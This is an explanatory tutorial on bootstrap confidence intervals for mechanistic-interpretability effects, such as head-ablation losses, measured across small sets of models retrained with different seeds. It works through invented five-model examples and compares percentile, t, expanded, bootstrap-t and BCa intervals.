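# Bootstrap confidence intervals for interpretability results across small sets of trained models

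## From one trained network to all the networks its training could produce

A neural network starts training with random weights and usually sees its training examples in a random order. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random choices may score equally well on a task and still differ internally. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, often find a mechanism in a handful of such networks and want to generalize to every network the same training could produce. A bootstrap confidence interval is one way to put a margin of error on such a claim. The bootstrap estimates how uncertain a result is by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected.

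The calculation takes only a few lines to describe. Most of the difficulty comes from deciding whether to treat models, prompts, or parts of a model as the data, and from having only five or ten models.

### What a seed changes

A *training recipe* is everything fixed before training starts: the architecture, the data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and their settings. A *training run* executes a recipe once and produces one trained model. The *seed* is the number that determines a run's random choices. The models available to a study are its *zoo*, and the *population* is all the models that the recipe could have produced.

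Some studies take a family of training recipes as their population. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses, using 18 combinations of settings with 15 runs of each. An average over the 15 runs of one combination describes one recipe, while an average over all 270 networks describes that grid of 18 recipes and could differ for another grid.

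The random choices in training are mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both across nine new training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models. Varying either one alone seems to produce most of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in language-model loss (the error score that training lowers) of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure comes from five models, so the ranking of the three means little.

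Retraining with the same seed can still produce a slightly different model, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, found that quality scores from 24 retrainings with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the random choices varied. The same-seed variation is smaller than the noise in the scoring itself.

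"Seed" means different things in different papers, so a reader has to check each one. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights but, because of a gap in the code, not the shuffling of the data, so all three runs of a group saw the same examples in the same order. The 40 seeds in *Certified Circuits* (2026) are 40 repetitions of the analysis, with no new training. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the extra seeds determine which random heads are removed as a control. All three uses are sensible, but the last two give no information about what a retrained network would look like.

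### What researchers measure inside a model

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An *attention head* is a component of a transformer that weighs the tokens available to it and carries information from some of them to the current token. A previous-token head, one of the simplest kinds, attends mostly to the token just before the current one.

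A *circuit* is a set of components, such as heads, that together are responsible for some behaviour. An *ablation* removes a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and measures how much performance drops. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used both ideas on a 16-head transformer that sorts the particle sprays of collider experiments. They found a circuit of six heads that kept 97.3% of the full model's score. (Random sets of six heads make a useful comparison here: the circuit beat about 96% of them, which is good but leaves a few random sets that did as well or better.)

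A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this limitation among the field's unsolved problems.

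Each of these tools can give one number per model, such as the accuracy lost in an ablation, the score of a probe, or the size of a circuit. This number is the *per-model effect*.

### Why the models are small

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to read a sequence one symbol at a time and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Each network had only six hidden units, so they could test all 64 subsets of units. For each subset, they replaced the units' activations with those from a different input and measured how often the output then followed that other input. They did this for all 512 cases the task allows, so these rates have no sampling error. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest subset whose replacement made the output follow the other input more than 90% of the time.

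All 30 networks solved the task perfectly. Ten had a circuit of two units, nineteen a circuit of three, and one needed four.

The same exercise is already infeasible for GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, because its 144 attention heads have more than 10^43 subsets. He and colleagues instead tabulated all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads.

Sets of trained models are also small because training takes a lot of compute. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 runs of each architecture with two, four or eight layers, but only five of each with twelve. The PolyPythias stop at 410 million parameters because the computing budget was limited. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) retrained BERT, an older language model of modest size by current standards, 25 times, and each run took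 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips. Sets of thirty or fifty models are therefore realistic for tiny networks, but sets of five are common for anything larger.

### A claim about the recipe

Most circuit analysis still looks at one model, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position*. The result can be a sound description of that model. Sellam and colleagues distinguish such a description from a claim about the procedure that produced the model. A claim about the procedure needs more than one training run.

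A bootstrap over models also needs a quantity that makes sense in every run. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small Pythia model handle noun phrases. If the model is retrained with another seed, there is basically no reason to expect the same two heads to do that job, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The accuracy lost by removing whichever head attends most strongly to the previous token is therefore a better per-model effect than the accuracy lost by removing head 2 of layer 4, because a researcher can find the previous-token head afresh in each model.

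In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Previous-token attention emerged at nearly the same stage of training in every run, but its location in the network varied considerably more.

With a suitable per-model effect in hand, the target of a claim about the recipe is its average over seeds:

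θ = E[L(S)]

Here S is a seed drawn at random, L(S) is the effect in the model which that seed yields, and E stands for the average over all the seeds that could have come up. Sellam and colleagues wrote the formula for test performance, but L can equally be the damage from an ablation. Nobody can train every seed, so the estimate is the mean over the n runs in the zoo:

θ̂ = (1/n) × [L̂(S₁) + L̂(S₂) + … + L̂(Sₙ)]

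The hats mark estimates. There is one on L as well, because researchers usually measure the effect in each model on a limited set of prompts. (In the 30 recurrent networks that hat comes off, since the experimenters computed every case.)

Choosing the average as the target treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise to average away, as Biderman and colleagues point out. The mean circuit size across the 30 recurrent networks is 2.7 units, a size that no individual network has, so the mean is a fair summary of the training recipe but describes any single network poorly. Researchers also need to define the population before measuring anything, because θ depends on whether it includes runs that fail to converge, as three of the eight runs in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) did.

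### Five invented models

In an invented example, a team trains five small transformers with the same recipe but different random seeds, which change both the initial weights and the order of the data. In each model, the team finds the strongest previous-token head, removes it, and records how much accuracy the model loses on a fixed task. The losses, from smallest to largest, are 30, 34, 40, 44 and 52 percentage points.

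The five values bear on three questions, which are easy to run together.

- How large is the average effect over all the models that this recipe could produce? This is θ, and more runs pin it down more tightly.
- How much do the models differ from one another? More runs give a better measurement of the spread, but they do not make it smaller. The spread is a property of the recipe.
- What will the next model show? Someone about to train a sixth model and rely on it cares about that model, and would remain unsure of it even with θ known exactly, because single models scatter around the average.

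The claim that "removing this head lowers accuracy by about X points in models of this kind" is normally about the average across such models, but readers easily mistake it for a prediction about the next one trained.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

If the team repeated the study by training five new models with new seeds, it would get a somewhat different mean. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the mean over many imagined repetitions. If the runs are independent, it equals σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the per-model effect in the population and n is the number of runs in each study. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs.

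The circuit sizes of the 30 recurrent networks have a standard deviation of about 0.53 units. The standard error of their mean is therefore about 0.10, and it would be about 0.24 with only five networks.

But a team with only five networks would not know the 0.53. It would have to estimate the spread from the same five values, and that estimate can be far off. If the proportions among the thirty held for the whole population, about one five-network study in ten would find a circuit of exactly three units in all five networks. That team would see no variation and would estimate its standard error as zero.

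A *confidence interval* is a range, computed from the data by a fixed procedure, that is meant to contain the true value. The procedure's *coverage* is the fraction of repeated studies in which the interval does contain it. A 95% interval comes from a procedure designed so that, if many teams each trained their own zoo from the recipe and computed an interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain θ.

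The 95% guarantee therefore applies to the procedure, not to any single interval it produces. A published interval either contains θ or doesn't, and readers can't tell which from the interval alone. People often say that θ has a 95% chance of lying inside the interval, but strictly this is wrong. That claim requires Bayesian statistics, which starts from assumptions about which values of θ were plausible before the data were collected.

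The tests that He and colleagues built for claims about circuits carry the same type of guarantee, that the rule will assert a false claim at most 5% of the time, whatever the network's true mechanism. To check this, they simulated 50,000 audits of a claim that was false by the narrowest possible margin, and the rule asserted it in 1.4% of them. Statisticians check coverage similarly, by inventing a population with a known θ, simulating thousands of small studies, and counting how many of the intervals contain θ.

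A 95% interval for θ is a range for the average across models, not a range that contains 95% of them. With enough runs, it becomes so narrow that nearly every individual model falls outside it. Describing the spread among models and predicting the result of the next one each require a separate interval.

The 95% is also only the rate at which the procedure is supposed to succeed. The actual rate depends on how well the zoo represents the population, and with five models it can be clearly lower. An interval can also reflect only what varied between the runs. The audits just described drew fresh inputs for one network at a time, so their 5% limit doesn't apply to a network from another seed. An interval from the three runs in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* would reflect only the effect of changing the initial weights while the data order stays fixed.

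## How to bootstrap an effect measured once per model

Once every model in the zoo has a per-model effect, the bootstrap needs nothing more from the models themselves. It works on a list of numbers, which for the five invented models is 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.52. The most common bootstrap interval, the *percentile interval*, takes five steps:

1. Reduce each model to one number, the per-model effect.
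2. Draw n models from the zoo with replacement, where n is the size of the zoo. This new set is a *resample*. Some models appear in it twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Compute the summary of interest, such as the mean, on the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000, and keep every result.
5. Sort the results and read off the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, the two values that enclose the middle 95%.

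Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the same procedure for any list of observations. Step 2 draws models with replacement because drawing five out of five without replacement would return the original set every time.

If a model supplies many measurements, the bootstrap keeps them together when it resamples models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests systems that describe another model's internal activations in words, using 6,000 answers about 20 secret words, with one target model per word. The study resampled the answers individually. It also resampled the 20 words and took all 300 answers for each word drawn, because those answers share a target model.

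Resampling should also match how the study obtained its models. Because the parenthesis networks form a fixed grid, a resample would draw 15 runs from each recipe rather than 270 from all the runs pooled together.

### Why resamples can stand in for new training runs

Training thousands of new sets of models to see how much their means vary is impractical, so the bootstrap treats the five existing models as the whole population, in equal proportions, and repeatedly draws new sets of five from it with replacement. Hesterberg calls substituting an estimate for something unknown the plug-in principle. Statisticians already do this when they use the sample's standard deviation for σ in σ/√n, and the bootstrap does it for the entire distribution.

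We write θ̂* for the mean of one resample. We cannot compute the actual study's error, θ̂ − θ, because θ is unknown. But we know the true average of the substitute population, which is the zoo's mean, θ̂ = 0.40. We can therefore compute the error θ̂* − θ̂ for every resample, and the spread of these errors estimates the spread of θ̂ − θ. For the five invented models, the standard deviation of the resample means is 0.034.

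The resample means centre on 0.40 rather than on θ, so the bootstrap cannot improve the estimate. Averaging 10,000 resample means gives 0.40 plus some noise.

Substituting the zoo for the full population of models works only as well as the zoo represents that population. Suppose one in ten models trained with the recipe hardly uses its previous-token head. A zoo of five will contain no such model 59% of the time, and then no resample can contain one either. With so few models, the percentile interval is also too narrow on average, even when the zoo isn't missing any unusual models.

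For a plain mean, the standard error formula is about as useful as the bootstrap. The bootstrap is more useful for medians, ratios and correlations, where formulas are awkward or need assumptions that a small set of models cannot support.

### All 3,125 resamples of the five models

With five models, random sampling is unnecessary because every possible resample can be listed. Each of the five places in a resample can hold any of the five models, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ordered resamples. Ignoring order leaves 126 distinct resamples, but these are not equally likely. The resample containing each model once can arise in 120 orders, while the one containing the 0.30 model five times can arise in only one.

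Because 2.5% of 3,125 is 78.125, the lower end of the interval is the 79th smallest mean. The lowest means come from resamples made up mostly of the 0.30 model:

| Resample mean | Draws other than 0.30 | Orders | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.308 | one 0.34 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.316 | two 0.34 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.320 | one 0.40 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.324 | three 0.34 | 10 | 31 |
| 0.328 | one 0.44, or one 0.34 and one 0.40 | 5 + 20 | 56 |
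| 0.332 | four 0.34 | 5 | 61 |
| 0.336 | one 0.34 and one 0.44, or two 0.34 and one 0.40 | 20 + 30 | 111 |

A resample of two 0.34s, one 0.40 and two 0.30s, for example, can be drawn in 5!/(2! × 1! × 2!) = 30 orders. The 62nd to 111th smallest means are all 0.336, so the 79th is 0.336.

Counting down from the largest mean gives the upper endpoint in the same way. 71 resamples have a mean above 0.468 and 20 have a mean of exactly 0.468, so the 79th largest mean is 0.468. The 95% percentile interval is therefore [0.336, 0.468]. It extends slightly further above the mean of 0.40 than below it because the 0.52 model is further from the mean than the 0.30 model.

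Papers differ in how they report these intervals. *ViterbiPlanNet* (2026), which trains networks to plan the steps of tasks in instructional videos, bootstraps scores from several training seeds and takes the 5% and 95% quantiles as a 90% interval. Its tables show the mean ± the full width of that interval. The five invented models have a 90% interval of [0.344, 0.460], which this format would report as 0.40 ± 0.116. Because the number after ± is usually half the interval's width, readers would think the interval is twice as wide as it is, so it is safer to print both endpoints.

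### Which effect size to resample

The choice of effect size determines what has to be recomputed in step 3. Any quantity estimated from the set of models has to be re-estimated in each resample. If it is kept at its original value, the interval leaves out the uncertainty in that estimate.

**A raw difference** is the simplest choice. In the invented example, it is accuracy with the head minus accuracy without it. The subtraction is done within each model before resampling, so each resample needs only a new mean. The result is in units that readers understand, but accuracy can't fall as far in a model that starts with low accuracy.

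**A standardised difference** divides the mean effect by a standard deviation, and papers need to state which one. Dividing by the standard deviation across models compares the effect with the variation between seeds. In the invented example that gives 0.40/0.086 = 4.65. Dividing by the standard deviation across prompts within a model gives a different number, which compares the effect with the variation between prompts. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Multilevel Standardized Effect Size* (Lai, 2020) considers trials that assign whole groups, such as schools, to a treatment. It divides the effect by the total standard deviation, √(σ²_W + σ²_B), which combines the variation within groups (W) with the variation between them (B). In a zoo the groups would be models.

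Whichever standard deviation is used, it has to be recomputed in every resample along with the mean. Resamples that repeat a few similar models have a tiny standard deviation and therefore a very large ratio. As a result, for the five invented models, the 95% percentile interval for the ratio of 4.65 runs from 3.7 to 13.1. (Five of the 3,125 resamples contain a single model five times and have a standard deviation of zero. Counting their ratios as infinite gives the upper limit of 13.1, and dropping them gives 12.7.) With five models, the raw difference is a much better choice.

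Circuit researchers often report an effect as **a share of a reference effect**. One version is the "logit difference recovered" in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). A logit is a model's raw score for a possible next token. The metric takes the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers with everything outside the circuit ablated, and divides it by the same gap in the intact model. Miller and colleagues found that such scores are very sensitive to the details of the ablation, so all the models in a zoo need the same ablation method. Otherwise, some of the spread between models will come from differences in method.

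The share of a full model's effect that a circuit recovers can be well over 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies sentences that mislead the reader partway through. One of its circuits recovered 20% of the full model's effect, and another recovered 348%.

Dividing by a reference effect can amplify errors when the reference is near zero. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) proves that an error of up to ε in predicting the effect of an intervention can become an error of up to ε/|Δ| in the normalised score, where Δ is the reference effect. In the language model studied, Δ was 0.239 for one arrangement of the input symbols and 3.184 for another, so the same ε can cause a normalised error about 13 times as large in the first arrangement. Low references can easily occur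 in practice. For example, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) divides by the full model's performance, and its models have low accuracy on the tasks before fine-tuning.

The average share across several models can be either the mean of the models' shares or the mean recovered effect divided by the mean reference effect. The two can differ widely, as a second invented zoo shows. Four of its models each have a recovered effect of 0.45 and a reference effect of 0.50, a share of 0.90. The fifth has a recovered effect of 0.06 and a reference effect of only 0.02, a share of 3.0.

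- The mean of the five shares is 1.32, with a 95% percentile interval of [0.90, 2.16].
- The ratio of the two means is 0.92, with an interval of [0.90, 1.02].

One model with almost no effect to recover dominates the mean of the shares. For the ratio of means, each resample has to recompute both the numerator and the denominator from the same drawn models. The two estimates also measure different quantities, since the ratio of means gives more weight to models with a large reference effect. If the target is the average share per model, the mean of the shares is the right estimate, but only when every reference effect is well away from zero. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) averages such ratios across six tasks, and a single task with a weak reference score could distort that average.

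Psychologists face the same problem. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, simulated the usual confidence intervals on normally distributed data, where the target was the ratio of the two population means. Intervals based on averaging individual ratios could fail badly, and more data made them worse because they narrowed around a biased value. The ordinary bootstrap of the ratio of means worked well if the average denominator was clearly different from zero. Franz's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the denominator should be less than a third of its mean, though coverage is still slightly too low with fewer than 15 observations. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reports similar failures for the delta method, a standard formula-based approximation, when the denominator is near zero.

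No adjustment of the percentile interval can completely fix this. Franz cites a theorem that any method which always gives a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated coverage, unless the true ratio is bounded. Fieller's method, which is older, allows infinite intervals. It includes every ratio ρ for which the mean numerator minus ρ times the mean denominator is compatible with zero. In one published dataset that Franz reanalysed, the upper limit was 498 with Fieller's method and below 10 with all the other methods he applied. The denominator was only just distinguishable from zero, so a huge upper limit was appropriate. For a circuit study, it is usually easier to report the raw recovered effect and the raw reference effect side by side.

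**A correlation across models** measures whether models with more of one property also tend to have more of another, for example whether ablating previous-token heads does more damage in models where those heads are stronger. Each model has a pair of numbers, and every draw has to keep the pair together, because drawing the two numbers separately would destroy the relationship being measured. For a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, the models also have to be ranked again in each resample.

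Five models are too few to bootstrap a correlation. In 300 of the 3,125 possible resamples, or nearly one in ten, only two different models appear. Two distinct points lie on a straight line, so the correlation in these resamples is exactly +1 or −1 if the two models differ on both properties. In another five resamples, the same model is drawn all five times and the correlation is undefined.

### Mean, median or trimmed mean

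The mean is the natural summary when the target is θ, the average over seeds, but one extreme model can change it a lot. If the fifth invented model had lost 0.95 instead of 0.52, the mean would rise from 0.40 to about 0.49, while the median would stay at 0.40. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the two that drops a fixed fraction of the lowest and highest values before averaging.

With only five models, this protection makes the interval wider:

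| Summary of the five invented models | Estimate | 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.400 | 0.336 to 0.468 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the lowest and highest value) | 0.393 | 0.313 to 0.493 |
| Median | 0.400 | 0.300 to 0.520 |

The trimming and the median are recomputed from the drawn models in every resample. The resample median is always one of the five original values, and it is 0.30, the lowest, whenever that model fills at least three of the five places. This happens in 181 of the 3,125 possible resamples, or 5.8%, so the 2.5% quantile is 0.30. The same count applies to 0.52, the highest value, so the interval covers the whole range of the data.

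Hesterberg warns that in a small sample, the bootstrap distribution of a median poorly approximates the true sampling distribution because it depends on the gaps between a few central values, but he adds that the percentile interval is not bad. With five models, for example, the full range of values misses the population median only if all five fall on the same side of it. For independent values from any continuous population, the probability of this is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. The wide interval is therefore close to what five models can support.

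The median and the mean also estimate different quantities. If most models in the population have a small effect and a few have a very large one, the median describes a typical model and can be far below θ. Researchers should choose between them before seeing the intervals.

### More resamples or more models

Resampling takes almost no compute, because each resample only averages a few stored numbers and no model has to be rerun. Hesterberg suggests 10,000 resamples for routine use, and about 15,000 to be 95% sure that the proportion cut off in each tail is within 0.25 percentage points of the intended 2.5%. Older advice to use 1,000 dates from when computers were slower.

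In the invented example, a run of 1,000 random resamples gives the exact upper end of 0.468 only about half the time, and otherwise usually gives 0.464 or 0.472. With 10,000 resamples, it gives 0.468 more than nine times in ten. More resamples would bring the result closer to [0.336, 0.468], the exact bootstrap interval for these five models, but would add no information about θ.

Only new training runs add information about the training recipe. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compared two methods for explaining the predictions of networks that estimate where a person is looking. With three seeds, an interval from resampling the test images excluded zero at one setting, but a test across seeds was far from significant. With five seeds, neither analysis found a clear difference. At another setting, the interval across seeds was about six times as wide as the interval across images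 (±0.58° against ±0.10°).

### An example with 22 models

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, applied the model-level bootstrap to 22 published models, 16 trained on text and 6 on DNA. They studied gated feed-forward networks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately and multiply one set of signals by another. The last weight matrix has one row per output, and in many models a single row produces far larger outputs than the others in its layer. They asked whether these high-gain rows also matter most to the model.

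In each model, they chose one high-gain row before measuring any damage, along with five random rows from the same layer as controls. They scaled each row to half its size and, separately, set it to zero, and recorded the percentage change in the model's loss. Percentage change is a safe measure when the intact loss is far from zero, and in one of the DNA models that loss was 6.385. The per-model effect was the change for the high-gain row minus the median change for the five controls.

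They then drew 22 of these effects with replacement 5,000 times and took the median each time. Halving the row gave a median gap of 0.60 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 3.06. Setting it to zero gave a median gap of 0.88, with an interval from 0.61 to 111.78. The high-gain row did more damage than the typical control in 18 of the 22 models when halved and in 20 when zeroed.

The upper end of 111.78 is correct. Removing the row changed the loss by between −0.79% and +698.87%, with most gaps close to zero and a few enormous. When a resample contains many of the badly damaged models, its median falls among their values. The upper end matches the 111.8% increase that the paper gives for one model, OLMo-7B, so it is probably that model's value. The lower end is more informative here because it shows that the typical gap is above zero, although the size of that gap is very uncertain.

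The researchers also asked whether the damage depends on how strongly the weights associated with the row concentrate in a single direction. They resampled the models, keeping each model's two values paired, recomputed the rank correlation 5,000 times, and dropped any resample in which it was undefined. The correlation was 0.074, with an interval from −0.391 to 0.513. The paper calls the two quantities essentially unrelated, which fits the estimate, but the interval is also consistent with a moderate correlation in either direction.

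Tzanakakis and colleagues do not present these comparisons as a formal test about a population, because their panel is small and is not a random sample from any defined population. Its models also differ in architecture, tokenization, training data and the objective used to measure loss. The five invented models all come from one recipe run with random seeds, which defines a population, so their interval can be an interval for θ. The intervals for the 22 models have no corresponding population value to estimate, and mainly show how much the median and the correlation depend on which models were in the panel.

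## Why the interval is too narrow with few models, and how to correct it

The percentile interval for the five invented models, [0.336, 0.468], is too narrow for its 95% label. If per-model effects are normally distributed, percentile intervals from five models contain θ only about 85% of the time. Two errors cause most of this shortfall, and both shrink quickly as the number of models grows. Skewed effects cause a further error that shrinks far more slowly.

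### Two errors that shorten the interval

The bootstrap treats the zoo as the whole population, so the variance of a single draw is the average squared distance from the zoo's own mean:

σ̂² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The zoo's mean sits in the middle of the data, closer to them than θ usually is. As a result, σ̂² is too small on average, by a factor of (n−1)/n. The ordinary sample variance s² divides by n−1 to undo this, but the bootstrap in effect divides by n. Its standard error for the mean is therefore

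σ̂/√n = √((n−1)/n) × s/√n

For the five invented models, s is 0.086 and s/√5 is 0.0385, while the resample means have a standard deviation of only 0.0344.

In a study with several recipes, how much the bootstrap underestimates the standard error depends on the number of runs per recipe. With two runs per recipe, the bootstrap standard error is 29% too small, however many recipes the study includes. Hesterberg encountered this problem in a British government survey of welfare cheating, which had two people in each stratum.

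The other error is that the interval extends too few standard errors to each side. The middle 95% of a roughly normal bootstrap distribution extends about 1.96, which would be right if σ were known. But a team that underestimates σ from its five models gets a short interval that is more likely to miss θ. For normally distributed effects, Student's t distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776 for five models, 2.262 for ten and 2.093 for twenty.

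Together, the two errors make the percentile interval behave like x̄ ± 1.96 × σ̂/√n when it should be x̄ ± t × s/√n. For normal effects, it then misses on each side with probability

P(T > 1.96 × √((n−1)/n))

where T follows the t distribution with n−1 degrees of freedom. Hesterberg tabulated the result:

| Models | Bootstrap standard error ÷ s/√n | 1.96 ÷ t quantile | Misses per side (nominal 2.5%) | Resulting coverage |
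|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 4.8% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 3.6% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 3.0% | 94.0% |

These rates come from the formula rather than from simulation. Real percentile intervals do slightly worse because their endpoints also vary with the chance skewness of each small sample.

### The interval cannot leave the range of the data

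Every resample mean lies between the lowest and highest effects in the set of models. If all the models' effects are on the same side of θ, the percentile interval cannot contain θ, whatever quantiles it uses.

In a continuous symmetric population, θ is also the median, so all n models fall on the same side of θ with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 1 − 2^(1−n), which is 75% for three models, 87.5% for four and 93.75% for five. This limit is above 95% only with six or more models.

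With three models, the 95% percentile interval runs from the lowest value to the highest, which is as wide as it can be. This is because one of the 27 ordered resamples repeats the lowest model three times, and its probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, is more than the 2.5% cut off in the lower tail. The same holds for the highest model. For a continuous symmetric population, the interval's coverage is exactly 75%.

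Skewness lowers the maximum coverage further. In an exponential population, where most values are small and a few are large, 63.2% of values lie below the mean. In a set of five models, all five fall below the mean about 10% of the time and all five fall above it 0.7% of the time. The interval misses the mean in both cases, so coverage cannot exceed about 89%.

### Wider intervals: t and expanded percentile

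The simplest remedy for a mean is the ordinary t interval:

0.40 ± 2.776 × 0.0385 = [0.293, 0.507]

Its width is 0.214, compared with 0.132 for the percentile interval. Its lower end is also below 0.30, the smallest effect in the zoo, and a percentile interval cannot extend below that value.

The t interval is exact when effects are normally distributed, but five models are too few to check normality. Hesterberg calls this exactness a bit of a red herring, since no real population is exactly normal. The t multiplier still helps in practice because it makes some allowance for uncertainty in s, even where that allowance is too small.

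Some summaries, such as a ratio of means, have no convenient standard error formula. One option is to multiply the bootstrap standard error by the t quantile, which gives [0.304, 0.496] here. This corrects the multiplier, but the standard error is still too small. For a mean, drawing n−1 models instead of n in each resample corrects the standard error exactly. The middle 95% of the means from all 625 ordered draws of four from the five invented models is [0.330, 0.475]. This is only slightly wider than before because the quantiles still correspond to 1.96 standard errors.

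Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval corrects both errors by taking more extreme quantiles of the ordinary bootstrap distribution. The new quantile has to lie as far out as the t interval would reach:

z′ = √(n/(n−1)) × t

For five models, z′ = 1.118 × 2.776 = 3.10, and a normal distribution has 0.1% of its probability above that value. The interval therefore runs from the 0.1% quantile to the 99.9% quantile. Among the 3,125 possible resamples, these are the fourth smallest and fourth largest means, 0.308 and 0.504. With ten models the lower quantile is 0.86%, and with twenty it is 1.59%.

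With 1,000 random resamples, the 0.1% quantile would depend on only the lowest one or two, so estimating such extreme quantiles requires far more resamples or the full list of possible resamples.

The expanded interval still cannot extend beyond the range of the data. With three or four models it equals that range, so its coverage for a symmetric population is 75% with three and 87.5% with four.

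### Bootstrap-t

The t interval relies on a printed table that is right for normal data. The *bootstrap-t* interval replaces it with a table made from the zoo itself. For a mean, the procedure is:

1. Compute the zoo's mean and its standard error s/√n, here 0.40 and 0.0385.
2. Draw a resample and compute its own mean θ̂* and its own standard error SE*.
3. Record t* = (θ̂* − 0.40)/SE*.
4. Repeat for many resamples and find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of t*.
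5. Multiply each quantile by 0.0385 and subtract the result from 0.40. The upper quantile gives the lower end of the interval, and the lower quantile gives the upper end.

For the five invented models, the two quantiles are −3.50 and 2.67, whereas the t table has −2.78 and 2.78. The interval is

[0.40 − 2.67 × 0.0385, 0.40 + 3.50 × 0.0385] = [0.297, 0.535]

(The five resamples that repeat a single model have an infinite or undefined t*, but they are too few to affect the quantiles.)

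The interval extends further above the mean than below it because resames with a low mean often have a small standard error. One resample contains 0.30, 0.40 and three copies of 0.34. Its mean is 0.344 and its standard error is only 0.016, so the mean of the population it was drawn from, 0.40, is 3.5 standard errors higher. If the real zoo is a similarly unlucky draw, θ could be 3.5 of the zoo's standard errors above 0.40.

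The bootstrap-t interval corrects for skewness and for uncertainty in the spread. It also removes the bootstrap's underestimate of the spread, because each t* divides a resample's error by that resample's own standard error.

The method is unstable, however. The value −3.50 depends heavily on the two lowest models, 0.30 and 0.34, happening to be close together. With three models, the method fails. A resample has a 3.7% chance of repeating the lowest model three times, which gives a t* of minus infinity. Repeating the highest model three times is equally likely and gives plus infinity, so the 95% interval is infinite in both directions.

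If a statistic has no standard error formula, step 2 needs a second bootstrap inside each resample. Hesterberg also reports that bootstrap-t suits means, medians and trimmed means but performs poorly for a correlation, unless the correlation is first transformed to stabilize its variance.

### BCa and the double bootstrap

Many papers and software packages use the *BCa* (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval. Like the expanded interval, it moves the quantiles, but for different reasons. It starts with a bias correction z₀, the normal quantile of the share of resample estimates below the original estimate. If exactly half lie below, z₀ is zero. In the invented example, 1,492 of the 3,125 resample means (47.7%) are below the original estimate of 0.40, so z₀ = −0.057.

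The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. BCa estimates it by leaving out one model at a time. For a mean this reduces to

a = Σdᵢ³ / (6 × (Σdᵢ²)^(3/2))

where dᵢ is the distance of model i from the zoo's mean. It is 0.019 here.

BCa then replaces the 2.5% and 97.5% levels with

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

where z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a normal quantile back to a probability. The new levels are 2.3% and 97.2%, and the resulting interval is again [0.336, 0.468]. (Some implementations count half of the 191 means that equal 0.40 as lying below it, which moves the upper end to 0.472.)

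If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula returns 2.5% and 97.5%, so BCa gives the same interval as the percentile method. Standard BCa doesn't adjust for the bootstrap standard error being too small or for uncertainty in s, though Hesterberg notes that it could be extended to do so. Using BCa with five models therefore doesn't fix the main problem, which is that the interval is too narrow.

The double bootstrap adjusts the quantiles by measuring how well the percentile method performs on the resamples. It draws a second layer of resamples from each first-layer resample and records the share of second-layer estimates that fall below the original estimate, which is 0.40 here. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these shares replace 2.5% and 97.5% as the levels used to read the interval's endpoints from the first-layer distribution. If the percentile method tends to give intervals that are too narrow,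 these levels move closer to 0% and 100%, which widens the interval. The double bootstrap needs no formula and works for most statistics, but its interval also stays inside the range of the data.

The reverse percentile interval, which some software calls the basic bootstrap, is a method to avoid. It reflects the percentile interval around the estimate and gives [0.332, 0.464] here. It is just as narrow, and for skewed data it extends further in the wrong direction.

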